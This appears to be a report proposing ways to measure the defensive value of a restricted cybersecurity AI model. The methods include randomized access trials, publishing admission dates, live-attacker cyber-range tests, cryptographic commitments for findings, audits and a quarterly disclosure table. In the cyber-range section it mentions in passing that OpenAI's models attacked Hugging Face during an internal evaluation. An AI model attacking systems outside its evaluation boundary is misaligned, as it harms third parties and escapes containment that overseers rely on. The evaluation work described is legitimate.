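A lottery also leaves some eligible hospitals waiting, but when places are scarce, some would have to wait however the developer chose among them. If the developer could admit every hospital at once, the delay would be hard to justify. It could instead admit them all and draw lots for something else, such as a month's help from an engineer. That would test Ee and Kraprayoon's claim that access achieves little without people to use it.

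If an organisation with access repairs a library that both groups use, it also protects the organisations still waiting, so the measured difference between the groups shrinks even though the model helped. The list of waiting organisations would interest attackers, so it should stay secret until the trial ends.

Nobody appears to have published such a trial of a restricted cyber model, but large companies have accepted the method for other AI tools. Mosk cites three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Access to a coding assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed by about a quarter. He also cites evidence that such gains shrink between writing code and shipping it, which is another reason to count installed fixes instead of findings.

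A single partner company could run a smaller version on its own programs. It would pair programs of similar size, language and exposure to the internet, then toss a coin to decide which program in each pair the restricted model scans. The public model would scan the other, with the same harness and the same number of engineering hours. After three months the models would swap, so that both scan every program and the second scan shows what the first missed.

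Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 products this spring, enough for 65 pairs. If the restricted model led to more fixes in at least 42 pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The result would apply only to that company, and engineers might distort it slightly by applying what they learned from one product to the other in its pair.

The company can publish totals without naming any program, so it would reveal little. But Anthropic would have to agree. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, the looser sharing rules cover findings about flaws and threats. They don't obviously extend to a comparison of two models.

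### Publishing who joined and when

Anthropic has admitted organisations in stages, though not as an experiment. If it published their names and admission dates, outsiders could compare each new group with those still waiting, without further help from Anthropic or its members.

Researchers already lack data because Anthropic has not named the roughly 150 organisations it admitted in June, or the more than 40 that joined the launch partners in April. Mosk's comparison with other large companies therefore stops in May. Even knowing whether and when Oracle joined would help, because researchers could then tell whether its June jump belongs with the companies that had access or with those that didn't.

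The published date should be the day an organisation first used the model, because many launch partners had it before the announcement.

For future admissions, Anthropic could choose the order by lottery. Otherwise, the best-prepared organisations would probably join first and look better because of their preparation. Suppose Anthropic admits 200 eligible organisations in four groups of 50, in January, April, July and October. Until October, researchers can compare organisations that have the model with similar ones that don't. After that, all 200 have it, so this design can't measure effects that take longer to appear.

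Naming a water utility might attract attackers who suspect that it has a long list of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic could wait a year before publishing the names, or give them to researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Utilities rarely publish CVEs, so the researchers would need another measure, such as how quickly an organisation updates its internet-facing servers.

For the organisations that have already joined, this design is probably the cheapest of all, because Anthropic presumably has every date on file.

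### Defending against a live attacker

None of these tests covers detecting and removing an intruder. An evaluator could test that on a cyber range running ordinary services, such as a simulated hospital's booking system. An attacker would start at an unannounced time. The defending model would read the logs and could patch software, cancel passwords or disconnect machines. The evaluator would record how soon the model detected the intruder, how much damage the intruder did, and how long the booking system was down. The test would also include days without an attack, to count false alarms.

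Evaluators should test the same attackers against the restricted model, the best public model, and human analysts working with each. The attackers should change their approach when a tactic fails, because stopping a predictable attacker is weak evidence that a defence works. An evaluator needs about 90 runs of each defender to distinguish one that stops 70% of intrusions from one that stops 50%. AISI's published attack results are based on ten runs.

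Balassone and colleagues tested a public model in live attack and defence. They settled their analysis plan before collecting data, and later studies should do the same. But 12 of their 23 matches were draws, and the most common result was that neither side captured anything while all services stayed up. Surviving an attacker who can't get in is weak evidence of good defence. They also did not systematically control the difficulty of the machines. A better version would use stronger attackers, give them longer than 15 minutes, and put every defender on the same set of machines.

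This design needs a developer's permission and a range with active defences, such as the one AISI has planned. It also needs good containment, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Intruders could learn from the logs of successful attacks, so the evaluator should publish the scores and withhold the logs. The results would show whether a model reduces the harm from an intrusion on a simulated network, but they may not hold for real hospitals, which have stranger equipment and more distracted staff.

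### Proving that a finding existed

Some of the best evidence for a restricted model has to stay secret until someone fixes the flaws. A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix its claim now and reveal the details later. Anthropic describes how its ledger of open-source findings does this:

1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format, with the fields in a set order and no spare spaces, so that the same content always produces exactly the same text.
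2. A public function called SHA-3-512 turns the text into a hash, a string of 128 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the text, or to write a second text with the same hash.
3. Anthropic publishes the hash and keeps the text.
4. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the text. Anyone can put it through the same function and see whether the hashes match.

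A hash protects a secret only if outsiders can't guess the text. If the text were only "flaw in OpenSSL", an attacker could hash likely sentences until one matched. The usual protection is to add a long random number. Anthropic's list of hashed fields doesn't include one, but it does include a technical description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a fingerprint of the demonstration code. Guessing all of that exactly would be about as hard as finding the flaw and writing the same report.

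Parts of the system are well designed. The hashed text includes the original severity ratings, so Anthropic can't quietly change them later. Anthropic also never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding.

The dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic says on its dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. If Anthropic wrote a text in June and dated it April, the hash would still match. Outsiders can rely only on the date someone outside Anthropic saved a copy. Garrity adds that Anthropic updated the ledger in bulk, so the date it gives for revealing a finding isn't the day readers could first see it.

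Outsiders can fix this with little effort. On 23 May, Coopersmith copied the dashboard's figures into an email to a public security list, creating a dated record that Anthropic can't alter. Someone could do the same with the full list of hashes after each update. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each version of the dashboard's data, and saving that hash would be enough to expose a later change.

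The April hashes are harder to follow up. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each one with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, while Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it would reveal the details after a fix was in place. If a maintainer never fixes a flaw, only the first promise requires disclosure. The April report also gives a 56-character hash for one unpatched flaw, which can't match a 128-character entry in the ledger. Readers can't trace that flaw unless Anthropic says which entry it became.

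A matching hash proves Anthropic had the text by the day somebody saved the hash. It doesn't prove the flaw mattered, or even that it was real. It also can't show how often the model was wrong, because Anthropic publishes hashes only for findings it has reported or plans to report. In November, the ledger had 7,349 entries for 37,966 candidates.

The hashed fields also omit the model's name. The ledger mixes findings from Mythos Preview with those from other Claude models, so an outsider who checks every hash still can't tell what the restricted model contributed. Adding the model, the harness and the cost of the run would make each entry far more useful without revealing anything that helps an attacker.

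The policy in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to flaws that Anthropic itself discovers, so most of the partners' work is outside the system. The partners could publish their own hashes, but none appears to have done so.

### Full records and outside audits

To judge how good a model is, outsiders also need to know about its failures. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the results Anthropic showed in April as "a highlight reel of spectacular successes", because outsiders didn't know how often the model had reported flaws in sound code.

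Anthropic could settle this with a delayed release. Before a scan, it would publish a hash of the plan and a date for releasing the results. Afterwards, it would publish a hash of the complete record, including rejected findings and failed runs. On the release date, perhaps a year later, it would publish everything about a random tenth of the candidates, except flaws that were still unfixed, and say how many it had withheld.

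In May, Anthropic promised to share more once users have widely installed the patches, but it gave no date and did not specify how many users that means. Its deadlines for individual flaws are also loose, because they allow 14-day extensions and broader exceptions, as Garrity pointed out in June. It would be easier to hold the company to a fixed date. The main risk of sharing more is that detailed records of successful searches would teach attackers how to search for flaws, so Anthropic might have to remove the model's working notes.

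An auditor could report sooner, because it would see the secret records and publish only totals. It would choose its own random sample, check each finding again and look for runs that the company left out. With a sample of 400, it could estimate the share of valid findings to within about five percentage points, even for the 129,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners reported. At half a day per finding, checking the sample would take one person 200 working days, or roughly a year.

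The six security firms that review Anthropic's findings come closest to being such an auditor, but Anthropic hires them and gives them the findings. Nobody appears to have audited the partners' totals. If the partners agreed, a government evaluator or an audit firm with security staff could do it. Either would handle details of thousands of unfixed flaws, so it should work on the companies' own computers and start with flaws they have already patched.

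### A minimum report

A developer could publish a short quarterly report without waiting for these experiments, and it should cover at least nine things. The last column of the table shows how much of this information Anthropic had published about its open-source scan by November.

| Item | What to report | Published by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Everything the model flagged, without duplicates | 37,966, before any checks |
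| Share reviewed | How many people checked, and how they chose them | 17%, with no full account of the choice |
| Valid findings | Real and new flaws, with known ones listed separately | One total that includes known flaws |
| Maintainers' severity ratings | The ratings and the scores behind them | Some ratings, without the scores |
| Fixes | Patches released after the report, with dates | A total, and dates for some flaws |
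| Installation | Share of affected systems updated after 30 and 90 days | Nothing |
| Cost | Model use and people's time for each fix | Model costs for a few programs |
| Harness | Version, tools and budget for each program | An outline from April |
| Public-model baseline | The same search with the best public model | Crash counts from a separate test |

Attackers can learn almost nothing useful from totals like these. A small company might worry that a high number makes it look careless, but an industry body could combine its figures with those of other companies.

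Installation is the hardest item to report. A browser maker can count automatic updates, but the maintainer of a free software library often doesn't know who uses it. A survey of a few hundred internet-facing servers would give a rough figure for some programs, and the report could leave the others blank.

The public-model baseline is easier to get than it sounds. An Opus model costs about a fifth as much as Mythos Preview, so it might have repeated Anthropic's $20,000 search of OpenBSD for under $4,000, not counting the time to check its findings.
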